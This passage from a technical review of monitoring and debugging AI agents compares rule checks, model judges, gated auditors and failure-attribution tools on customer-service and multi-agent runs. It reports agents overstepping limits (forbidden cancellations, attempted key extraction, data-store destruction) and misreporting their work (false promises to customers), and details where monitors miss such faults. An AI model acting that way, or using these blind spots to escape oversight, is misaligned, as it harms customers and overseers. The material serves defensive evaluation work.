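| False promise | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% | 16% |
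| **Recall, all faults** | 67% | 61% | 86% | 99% | 84% |
| **False-positive rate** | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| **Correct step named, of faults caught** | 100% | – | 84% | 75% | 89% |

The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because all 50 faults of a type share one pattern. They miss a second lookup of the order because it uses a valid order number and returns real data, and none of the eight rules requires a policy lookup. The rules also don't check the text of the reply, so they can't detect a false promise. The false-positive rate of zero is weak evidence about live use, because the fault-free runs all came from a script written to satisfy the rules.

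The step judge caught all 50 wrong-tool faults, but its instructions may have helped, since they list the fault types and give a repeated order lookup as an example of a wrong-tool fault. It raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could then be as low as 55%.

When the fault was a step the agent had carried out, the step judge identified that step every time it raised an alarm. Its location score is lower because of the early stops, where the fault is a missing action and Mohammadi labels it at the last step before the gap. In 34 of the 48 early stops it caught, the step judge gave a step number that didn't exist in the run. It was less reliable at identifying the type of fault, and chose the wrong type in 29% of the cases it caught.

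### A ninth rule that fitted the script too closely

Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the procedure's exact sequence, including the policy lookup. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and flagged none of the 100 sound runs.

The rule did much worse on an agent that chose its own steps. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases in place of the script. The original checks, which also compared the outcome with the correct one, passed 47 of these runs, but the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47. Of those 27, 25 escalated the case more than once, 17 escalated without checking eligibility, and 2 looked up the customer twice; some runs did more than one of these. Most of these deviations were untidy but harmless, because the procedure requires an eligibility check before money moves, and escalating a case moves no money. A looser version of the rule that allowed extra steps still flagged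 the 17 runs without an eligibility check.

The original checks failed 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. When Mohammadi gave these runs to the step judge, it flagged only 6, but it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the 7 runs it missed, the agent had replied as if it had resolved the case, whereas the planted runs end with a holding message. Recall can therefore be much higher on planted faults than on an agent's own mistakes of the same type.

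### Why a source rule passes the $480 refund

The first of the eight rules requires every amount to have a source. In the notation of the earlier refund rules, it would be:

```
Source rule:  ALWAYS, for every amount a:
              issue_refund(a) → ONCE tool_result_contains(a)
```

The lamp refund passes this rule, as it passed Gurram's check for unsupported numbers, because 480 appears in the result of `lookup_order`. The rule can also flag a correct refund if the agent had to calculate the amount:

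| Items the customer returned | Refund | Correct? | In an earlier tool result? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | $48 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| The lamp | $480 | No | Yes | Pass |
| Everything except the lamp | $432 | Yes | No | Flag |

Mohammadi planted the skipped checks so that they pass this rule too. The faulty agent refunded the order total, which appears in the lookup result, so it passed the source rule and triggered only the rule about the missing check. In 25 of these 50 runs, the agent also refunded too much, because the desk should have deducted a restocking fee. No rule flagged the overpayment, because the rule that compares amounts needs a figure from the skipped eligibility check.

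If the shop had a tool that returned the authorised refund for the lamp, the fourth rule would compare 480 with 48 and flag the run. This comparison does the same job as the price rule, but somebody would have to build the tool and make the agents call it.

### Recall without detection

The reply judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs that had a wrong-tool fault, but it can't have detected the fault because it reads only the request and the reply. Both are identical to those in the sound run that Mohammadi started from, and the judge also flagged the sound versions of those 17 runs.

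Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its original and subtracts one flag rate from the other:

*paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged*

For wrong-tool faults, this gives 34% − 34% = 0. The difference is 0 for all four faults that leave the reply unchanged, and it would be 0 for any model that sees only the request and reply, however capable.

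The reply judge's recall differs between faults because they occur in different kinds of case. The judge flagged 13 of 17 sound runs that ended in a full refund but none of 50 that escalated because the return window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only when a refund is due, and the judge's recall on them reached 74% and 76%. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, though the judge's input hadn't changed.

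Across all fault types, paired discrimination was 16 percentage points for the reply judge, 83 for the step judge, and slightly below zero for the small step judge. The small step judge had the highest recall of the five, at 99%, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, not because it could tell faulty runs from sound ones. A company that tested judges only on faulty runs would have chosen it. It still identified the correct step in three quarters of the faulty runs it flagged, so it might help someone who already knows that a run went wrong.

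### The effect of instructions

The step judge gets more information than the reply judge and also has different instructions. To separate these effects, Mohammadi gave the model every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. The model still flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented arguments and 6 of 50 wrong-tool faults. It caught any of these faults only when given the steps, and it caught the subtler two, invented arguments and wrong-tool faults, reliably only when also told to check each step.

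Neither instruction made the step judge check the reply properly. Of the four invented promises Mohammadi used, it caught the one about a voucher in all 8 runs, but the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The step judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with 92% confidence. A separate judge that only compares the reply with the tool results might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

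Voting didn't help either. It took 30.2 seconds per run instead of 10.4 and caught slightly fewer faults. Repeated readings can correct random errors, but the model usually made the same error each time. Of the 42 false promises that the voting judge missed, 32 had no votes against them.

### Judging the conversation or the data

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared judges on 2,160 runs in which the agents made their own mistakes. The runs come from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Im scored each run in several ways:

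- **Native scoring** compares the database at the end of the run with the correct result, which the benchmark supplies for each task.
- **A model judge** reads the conversation and tool calls and passes or fails the run. A second version also receives the company's policy document.
- **A write check** is a rule that compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the data, and whether the agent made one.

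Native scoring and the basic model judge, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on only 56.2% of runs. The write check agreed with native scoring on 76.1% of runs and with the model judge on 78.2%. The model judge was consistent, giving the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it was lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed native scoring.

In one of these runs, a customer asked an airline agent for a cancellation that policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled the booking anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Native scoring failed the run because the database was wrong, but the model judge passed it.

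To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts, then settled their disagreements. They found 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden change to the data. In 53 runs, including those 11, the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, for example by changing the wrong item or failing to make a change. Another 55 runs were correct in every respect. Im also gave the same 120 runs to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. The model judges in the table read full transcripts, and the first column is an estimate for all 2,160 runs.

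| Judge | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes missed, of 11 | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
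| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 51 | 40 |

The write check gets a perfect score on forbidden changes by definition. It flags every change the benchmark doesn't expect, and Im counted a change as forbidden if the benchmark expected no change and the human labellers judged it wrong. The model judges' misses are more informative, because a careful reader with the policy could have caught these cases.

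The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 34 wrong decisions, compared with 6 for GPT-4.1-mini. But when it also had the policy document, it marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures, which would make it useless for blocking runs automatically. The same document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini. A company therefore can't assume that giving a judge more information will improve its verdicts, and should retest the judge on correct runs after every change of model or prompt.

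None of the judges was good at deciding whether an agent had complied with the policy. A judge that always answered "compliant" would have agreed with the human labels about 69% of the time, and none of the actual judges did significantly better. The two people also found this hard, agreeing on 65% of runs at first and 74% after they clarified the criteria.

The write check missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The write check would also miss the error in the $480 refund, because the customer was owed a refund and the agent issued one.

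The write check also requires specifying in advance whether a task calls for a change. The benchmark includes this answer, but a live service doesn't have it. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request. That would work where the answer is always the same, but an airline may have to grant one cancellation and refuse the next, depending on the fare and the timing. The company would then need a rule for determining the answer from the booking, so it would again have to write detailed rules.

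### A verifier that saw too little

Im also tested whether a model could stop forbidden changes before they happened. Without a check, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of runs. Im added a GPT-4.1-mini verifier that reviewed each proposed change. In the strictest version, the agent had two chances to correct a rejected change before the system blocked it. None of the versions significantly reduced forbidden changes.

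One possible reason, based on the traces, is that the verifier received only the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters to save space. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the cut removed it. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the system eventually blocked the change. In another run, the shortened record omitted the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Im found this problem in two runs and didn't measure how often it occurred, but nearly 60% of tool results in the retail tasks were longer than 800 characters.

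### Letting rules choose what the model reads

A company that can't afford to have a model read every agent action could use rules to pick out the ones worth reading. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested this arrangement in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Before each action, a set of rules called the gate checks the proposed action and the agent's earlier steps. Some rules cover a single action, such as a risky shell command, and others cover a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 audits the action before the agent can carry it out and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags a run after one malicious or three suspicious verdicts.

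The researchers didn't write the final gate rules themselves. They started with one broad rule, which selected any action that could change something or send information out, and a general audit prompt. Over five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised both after seeing examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and safe runs it had flagged. The researchers kept a revision only if it increased this score:

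*J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)*

The evaluation compared the result with two baselines on 149 recorded runs of OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. One baseline audited every action, and the other used the original gate and prompt.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
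| Original gate and prompt | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate and prompt | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and raised half as many false alarms, but it also missed more harmful runs. If 1 run in 100 were harmful, its precision would be about 11%, versus about 7% for full auditing. Its false-positive rate may be higher on other runs, since it was 24.2% on a separate set of 74. The test runs were also relatively clear cases, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those on which the benchmark's rules and model judge agreed.

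The original gate sent most actions to be audited, yet recall was less than half that of full auditing. Skipped actions alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the general audit prompt probably caused much of it. Tuning changed the gate and the prompt together, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

Full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that led to the alarm. Two of those actions were mouse clicks, which the benchmark records by element number without the button's text, so no rule could have identified what the agent was clicking. In the other five runs, the model audited the relevant actions but gave verdicts too mild to flag the run.

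Some of the detections were refusals by Anthropic's safety filters, which rejected 15 of the tuned system's 347 audit requests, apparently because the traces contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as an alarm. In one case, the filter stopped rejecting the request once the researchers removed "silently" from the agent's task. Of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned system caught, 14 depended entirely on a refusal. Without detections that depended on refusals, recall could be as low as 55.6% for the tuned system and 64.2% for full auditing. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible precaution in live use, but a reviewer can't learn from the refusal what the agent did wrong.

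Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on multi-agent systems. In one, an outsider tried to extract a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. With or without the gate, the system flagged all ten attack runs in each scenario and none of the ten harmless runs. The gate reduced token use by 82% and 86%. None of the harmless runs involved legitimate sensitive operations, which are the most likely source of false alarms.

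For the shop, a gate that selects every call to `issue_refund` would include every overpayment and skip nearly everything else the agents do. But in the design by Zhang and colleagues, the auditor reads only the recent records of the agent about to act, so it would lack the lamp's price, as would an AgentSpec rule limited to the payments agent's history.

### The cost of two stages

Every action goes through the gate, and only some go on to the model. If *c*<sub>rule</sub> is the cost of checking one event against the rules, *c*<sub>model</sub> the cost of one model audit, and *p* the share of events that the gate passes on, then:

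*cost per event = c*<sub>rule</sub> *+ p × c*<sub>model</sub>

The gate saves money when *c*<sub>rule</sub> is less than (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>model</sub>, the cost of the audits it avoids. Rules use no tokens, so *c*<sub>rule</sub> is zero when cost is measured in tokens. In the OpenAgentSafety test, full auditing used about 5,870 tokens per action (47,800 ÷ 8.15). The tuned gate sent roughly 29% of actions to the model (2.33 ÷ 8.15), so the formula gives about 1,680 tokens per action. The actual figure was about 1,790.

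The difference arises because *c*<sub>model</sub> isn't constant. The actions a gate selects tend to need longer audits than the ones it skips. In the simulated attack on the data store, the gate sent about 8% of actions to the model, which should have cut token use by 92%. But the average audit grew from 4,200 to 7,600 tokens, so the saving was only 86%. A company that estimates its costs from the average audit without a gate will set its budget too low.

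### The recall of two stages

The model can catch only what the gate passes on. Suppose that 100 runs are harmful, that the gate passes on 90 of them, and that the model would catch 80 of the 100 if it read them all. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the model catches 80% of the 90, so the system finds 72:

*0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72*

The result changes if the gate's misses and the model's are related. If the model would also have missed the 10 runs that the gate stopped, the system finds 80. If the model would have caught all 10, the system finds only 70. Even a perfect model would find no more than 90. Sending the model a random 5% of what the gate rejects, as OpenAI does with its probes, would raise the share found from 72% to only 72.4%.

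The refund desk is a real example of related misses. If the eight rules acted as a gate for the step judge, they would send it 200 of the 300 faulty runs, and it would catch 198 of the 300, or 66%. If the misses were unrelated, the rules' recall of 67% and the judge's recall of 86% would give a combined recall of only 57%. The actual figure is higher because both tend to miss false promises. The judge would still catch far fewer faults than the 257 it caught by reading every run, mainly because the gate would discard all 50 wrong-tool faults.

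The rules and the judge could instead both check every run, and either could raise an alarm. On the refund desk, this would catch 259 faults, only two more than the judge alone, at the full cost of the judge. The rules would still be worth running, because they cost almost nothing and don't need a model to raise an alarm. But neither arrangement would catch the 41 false promises that both the rules and the judge missed.

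A rule that works well as an alarm may therefore be a poor gate. An alarm should match faults and little else, or staff will stop reading it, whereas a gate can match any action that might do damage because the model will then examine those actions.

### Speed

A check that runs before an action also delays it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) timed rules and model judges on the same task, although it monitored a driving model, not a group of agents. The model writes its next manoeuvre and plans a path, and each monitor checks whether the two match. The manoeuvre and path didn't match in 26 of 100 cases.

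| Monitor | Median time | Mismatches caught, of 26 | Sound cases flagged, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.0021 seconds | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 seconds | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 seconds | 23 | 16 |

The rules were about 1,800 times faster than DeepSeek and about 14,500 times faster than Qwen, but they caught far fewer mismatches. Part of the accuracy gap arises because the models had information about the lane's position that the rules didn't have. Qwen was the slowest, although it is a small model. It ran on the researchers' own hardware and wrote nearly 4,800 tokens per case, mostly reasoning. A fourth monitor, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities instead of writing text. It took about a tenth of a second and caught 23 mismatches, but it also flagged 22 sound cases.

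The driving model produces a new plan every tenth of a second, so DeepSeek could check only about one plan in 38. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice a four-second delay, but delays add up over a whole run. If each audit took 3.75 seconds, auditing all 8.15 actions in an average OpenAgentSafety run would add about 31 seconds, while the tuned gate's 2.33 audits would add about 9. One DeepSeek check in 20 took more than 12 seconds, much longer than the median.

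## Finding the step that made a multi-agent run fail

The price rule flags the refund run at step 6, but the mistake that needs fixing came earlier. The run has only seven steps, so a person can find the mistake by reading the trace. Multi-agent runs on web research tasks can exceed 100 steps and contain several mistakes, some of which the agents later correct, so debugging them requires a way to identify the mistake that made the run fail.

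### The decisive step

The usual definition relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, and leave everything before it unchanged:

*a mistake at step t is decisive if the original run failed and the run with step t corrected succeeds*

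If several steps meet this condition, they choose the earliest, which is the decisive step.

If the records agent had reported 48 in step 4, the shop would have refunded $48. The coordinator could also have prevented the failure at step 5 by checking the figure against the order before asking for the refund. Either correction would have worked, but step 4 comes first, so under the definition it is the step that made the run fail, and the records agent is responsible.

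This result depends on whether asking for "the amount" in step 2 was a mistake or just loose wording, because the definition covers only mistakes. That is debatable, and the trace doesn't settle it. Asking for the price of the lamp would probably have prevented the error. If an annotator counts the vague request as a mistake, step 2 becomes the decisive step and the coordinator becomes responsible.

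Choosing the earliest step is also a convention. It shows where the run went wrong, but the best place to fix it may be later. A check at step 5 would catch wrong figures from the records agent whatever their cause, so adding one might help the shop more than rewording the request in step 2.

The definition also assumes that the later steps will succeed once the error is corrected. Agents' outputs can vary from run to run, so a correct message in step 4 makes a $48 refund very likely but doesn't guarantee it.

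*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for a slightly different step, the first failure from which the run never recovers. For the refund, this is also step 4. But in one web research run, the original label marked a failure that the coordinator recovered from by switching from a browsing agent to a file-reading agent. *AgentRx* instead marks a later step, where the system relied on an invented file path.

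### The first catalogue and benchmark

MAST, one of two projects from 2025 that shaped this field, is a catalogue of failure types by Cemri and colleagues. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as 14 types in three categories: specification problems (for example, an agent ignores its assigned role), misalignment between agents (one withholds information that another needs), and poor verification (nobody checks a result). MAST comes with 1,022 runs, but these have no labels for decisive steps.

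A failure type describes a run but doesn't identify where it went wrong. At least three types fit the refund: the records agent withheld the 48, it didn't ask which amount the coordinator wanted, and no agent verified the figure.

The other project is Who&When, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built to test whether models can find the decisive step. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of these systems were generated automatically, each for a single question, and ran for at most 10 steps. One, Microsoft's Magentic-One, is a general-purpose system designed by people. It has a coordinator and four other agents, and its failed runs took 5 to 130 steps.

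Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussing them.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the original question.

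| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole trace helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but this method was worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. The best method for finding that step barely beat random guessing. On the longest runs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods found the step close to 0% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length, did not consistently do better.

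When any answer within five steps of the label counted as correct, accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose to 43% for the method that read the whole trace. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

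### Better prompts and doubtful labels

The poor result came partly from how the researchers had asked the question. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, repeated the test and noticed that GPT-4o sometimes named a step that didn't exist, as Mohammadi's step judge did on the refund desk. After they numbered the steps in the trace and added the guidelines that the human experts had followed, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%. GPT-5 also scored 24% on these runs, but it scored 46% on the shorter runs from generated systems, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

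The labels were another problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, for reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In 9 runs, the agents made several separate attempts at the task, and each attempt had its own mistake.
- In 5 runs, the fault lay between two agents. In one of them, the coordinator told the browsing agent to click on something that wasn't there, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem.
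- In 7 runs, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the runs with a clear label and only 7% of those with an uncertain one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. The split may make the models look more accurate than they are, because the researchers appear to have done the review after seeing where the models disagreed with the labels. Still, no method can score close to 100% on long runs if experts can't agree on the right answer in a large share of them.

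### AgentRx and rules written after the fact

AgentRx gives the model judge more evidence to work with. It combines rule-based checks with a judge, but a model writes the rules for each failed run:

1. It converts the trace into a common format.
2. A model writes general rules from the tool descriptions and any company policy, and more specific ones from the task and the run so far.
3. Code or a second model call checks each step against the rules and records every violation with its evidence.
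4. A model judge reads the trace, the violations and a checklist of nine failure categories, then names the critical step and its category. It can overrule a violation that seems irrelevant.

In one customer service run, the agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that counted the options in the tool's result, and the number was different. For the refund, AgentRx might generate a rule that the records agent's figure must equal the price of the returned item. That rule would fail at step 4, two steps earlier than the price rule, and nobody at the shop would have had to think of it beforehand. But the model would have to infer that the coordinator needed the item price.

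Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs they had labelled by hand. The table compares it with GPT-5 judging the same runs without the extra evidence. They tried several settings and reported the best one for each group of runs, so the table also includes a single setting that used both the rules and the checklist. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the method identified the exact step.

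| Failed runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx, single setting | AgentRx, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 from τ-bench (customer service) | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| 42 from Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 44 from Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| 45 from MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The researchers report an average improvement of 75% over the earlier Who&When method. The average improvement over GPT-5 alone is only about 19%, even with the best settings. The rules helped most on τ-bench and the mixed runs. On Flash, the best setting used only the checklist. A typical Flash run has just three steps, so even a random guess would often be right.

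The failing step is still hard to find in long web research runs. AgentRx identified the right step in 36% of the Magentic-One runs, and its answers were on average 12.4 steps away from the labelled step, compared with 22.5 for GPT-5 alone. These runs come from the Who&When benchmark, but Barke and colleagues relabelled them under their own definition, so the 36% isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's earlier scores.

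A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it hadn't. AgentRx selected step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agents, although the block was a consequence of that earlier mistake. The price rule could mislead a judge in the same way, because its violation appears at step 6.

The added evidence also costs money. GPT-5 alone cost $0.05 per run, while the cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its rules at once, cost $0.18. That is little compared with paying a person for the 20 minutes or more they needed for each run, but a company would probably not want to pay it for every run, including successful ones.

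### Recognising a type of failure is easier than locating it

Models score much higher when they only have to say whether a type of failure occurs somewhere in a run. AutoRAS, which designs multi-agent systems automatically, uses a model to look for nine types of failure based on MAST. To test this monitor, Yue and colleagues labelled 100 runs by hand, which gave them 900 yes-or-no answers:

| Model used as monitor | Answers that matched the human labels | Cost |
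|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | $4.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | $3.62 |

These figures probably make the monitor look better than it is, because most types of failure are absent from most runs. If 11% of the labels were "yes", a monitor that always answered "no" would score 89%. Yue and colleagues don't report the actual share, but 11% is the rate they used for a random monitor in another test. The runs also came from multiple-choice and maths questions, which tend to produce shorter traces than web research.

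The study didn't ask the models to locate failures, so contrasting its results with the low scores on Who&When means comparing different models on different runs. Still, there is good reason to expect the contrast. A monitor could correctly report poor verification in the refund run by noticing that no agent checked the figure, without knowing that the records agent had confused two numbers in step 4.

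Identifying the type of the failure that mattered is even harder. With its best settings, AgentRx chose the correct category out of nine in 47% of the τ-bench runs and 46% of the Magentic-One runs. A dashboard of failure types can therefore be fairly accurate across thousands of runs but still give a developer little help with a particular run.

### Rewinding a run by hand

All of these methods infer the cause from a finished trace. A developer can test the diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the rest of the task.

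Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built AGDebugger, a tool for this. Five developers had told the researchers that they debugged agents by saving all the messages in a text file and reading it afterwards. Two runs the researchers chose for their study had 71 and 90 messages, and each run was more than 6,000 words long.

AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, including anything a tool might change, such as the page open in an agent's browser. A developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it, and let the agents continue from there. A chart shows the original conversation and the edited versions. To test the refund diagnosis, the developer would return to step 4, change 480 to 48, and see how much the payments agent refunds.

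Fourteen people used AGDebugger, first to find out why a team of agents had failed and then to steer it towards the right answer. They mostly made instructions more specific, simplified what an agent had to do, or changed the coordinator's plan. The study also found that developers have trouble telling whether an edit had any effect, which remains an unsolved problem.

### DoVer's automated edits

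DoVer automates the same procedure, using parts of AGDebugger:

1. A model divides the failed run into attempts, each beginning where the coordinator makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected step and agent and gives a reason.
3. The model rewrites the coordinator's plan or one of its instructions to another agent.
4. The system restores the saved state from just before that point, inserts the new text and continues the run. It does this three times for each edit.

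DoVer can edit only the coordinator's messages. In the refund run, it could reword the vague request in step 2 or add a check at step 5, but it couldn't correct the records agent's report in step 4.

If at least two of the three reruns succeed, DoVer treats the suspected cause as validated. If the agents follow the edited instruction in at least two reruns but the run still fails, clear progress toward the answer counts as partial validation, and little or no progress counts as refutation. Everything else is inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

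Ma and colleagues tested DoVer with GPT-4o on web research tasks from two benchmarks, AssistantBench and GAIA, and on maths problems from GSMPlus:

| Tasks | Edits tested | Successful reruns | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
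| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. A judge that only reads traces might have made the same wrong diagnosis, with no rerun to contradict it.

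Inconclusive results can also reveal gaps in the agents' tools. After one edit, the browsing agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

The success rates are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. The model that writes the edits is given the correct answer to the task, so an edit may succeed because it steers the agents towards that answer, even if the diagnosis is wrong. The main results also include no unedited reruns for comparison, so they don't show how many runs would have succeeded on a second try anyway. Ma and colleagues tested two methods that had the model criticise and revise its work after the run ended. These rescued none of 26 failed GAIA cases, but they didn't restart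 runs from the middle.

DoVer also found that different edits could each rescue the same run, which is evidence against a single decisive step. Ma and colleagues therefore judge a debugging method by whether it fixes the run and don't require it to name the labelled step. That suits a developer who wants working software, but a shop that has to explain an overpayment to its auditors would still want to know which agent made the mistake.

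### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a developer suspects the vague request in step 2. The developer rewinds the refund run to that point, changes "the amount" to "the price of the lamp" and reruns it once. The shop refunds $48. The new wording may have fixed the problem, or the records agent may have happened to pick the right figure this time.

To tell the difference, the developer needs repeated runs both with and without the change. Suppose these are the results:

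| Request in step 2 | Correct refunds | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| "The amount" | 2 | 8 |
| "The price of the lamp" | 8 | 2 |

With the original wording, 2 runs in 10 succeed, so a single successful rerun could easily be luck. Twenty runs give much stronger evidence. If the wording made no difference, 8 or more of the 10 successes would fall in the second row only about 1.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The success rate rose by 60 percentage points in these runs, but a 95% confidence interval for the true increase is about 16 to 80 points.

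With the same figures, three reruns can still lead to the wrong conclusion. If an edit does nothing and the success rate stays at 20%, DoVer will validate a wrong diagnosis 10.4% of the time, because at least two of the three reruns will succeed by chance. If the edit raises the rate to 80%, DoVer will fail to validate a correct diagnosis 10.4% of the time, because fewer than two reruns will succeed. Many failed web research tasks probably have a success rate well below 20%, which would make false validation rarer. Only reruns without an edit can establish the rate for a particular task.

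With repeated runs, a step can also be more or less decisive. The clearer request raises the chance of a correct refund from about 20% to about 80%, while a corrected report in step 4 might raise it to nearly 100%. An annotator who has to choose one step can't record that both matter, or how much.

### What a trace needs for replay

Rerunning part of a task is risky if the agents act on the real world. A developer who rewinds the refund run to step 4 restores the agents' state, but the customer still has the $480. If the payments agent then calls the live version of `issue_refund`, the shop pays a second time.

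A safe replay has to treat each action according to its effects:

| Action | What the replay should do |
|---|---|
| `lookup_policy` | Return the stored policy, because the shop may have changed it since |
| `lookup_order` | Return the stored result, because the live order may now show the $480 refund |
| `issue_refund` | Simulate the payment |
| Message to the customer | Record the text without sending it |

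Stored results work only while the agents make the same calls as before. If the correction succeeds, the payments agent will call `issue_refund(48)`, but the trace contains only the result of `issue_refund(480)`. The shop therefore needs a simulator or a test account for payments.

The replay must also give each agent the information it had at the time. For the refund, that means the instructions and full message history of all three agents, the model versions and settings, the tool definitions, and the stored tool results. A default OpenTelemetry trace leaves out most of this. If the provider has withdrawn the original version of a model, the developer can only test how a different model behaves.

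Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they couldn't rerun the published failures in MAST or Who&When, because those logs contain messages but not the agents' saved state. They had to repeat the tasks and collect new failures. Adding saved states to a second agent framework took considerable engineering work, and their method doesn't cover systems whose agents work at the same time. Their experience fits a conclusion in Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logging, that detailed logs may still not provide enough evidence.

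### Planting faults to see how they spread

Developers can also plant a known fault, as Mohammadi did to test judges, and watch how it spreads. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that does this in an existing multi-agent system.

The developer marks points in the program such as the start of a phase, a tool call or a message to another agent. The tracing tool records these in OpenTelemetry format. It also adds its own spans for sending and receiving messages, which OpenTelemetry's conventions lack, and each one identifies the sender and receiver. The developer runs the task once normally and once with a planted fault, then compares the two traces. A label on the affected span identifies the fault.

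| Place | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay, loss, shortened text |
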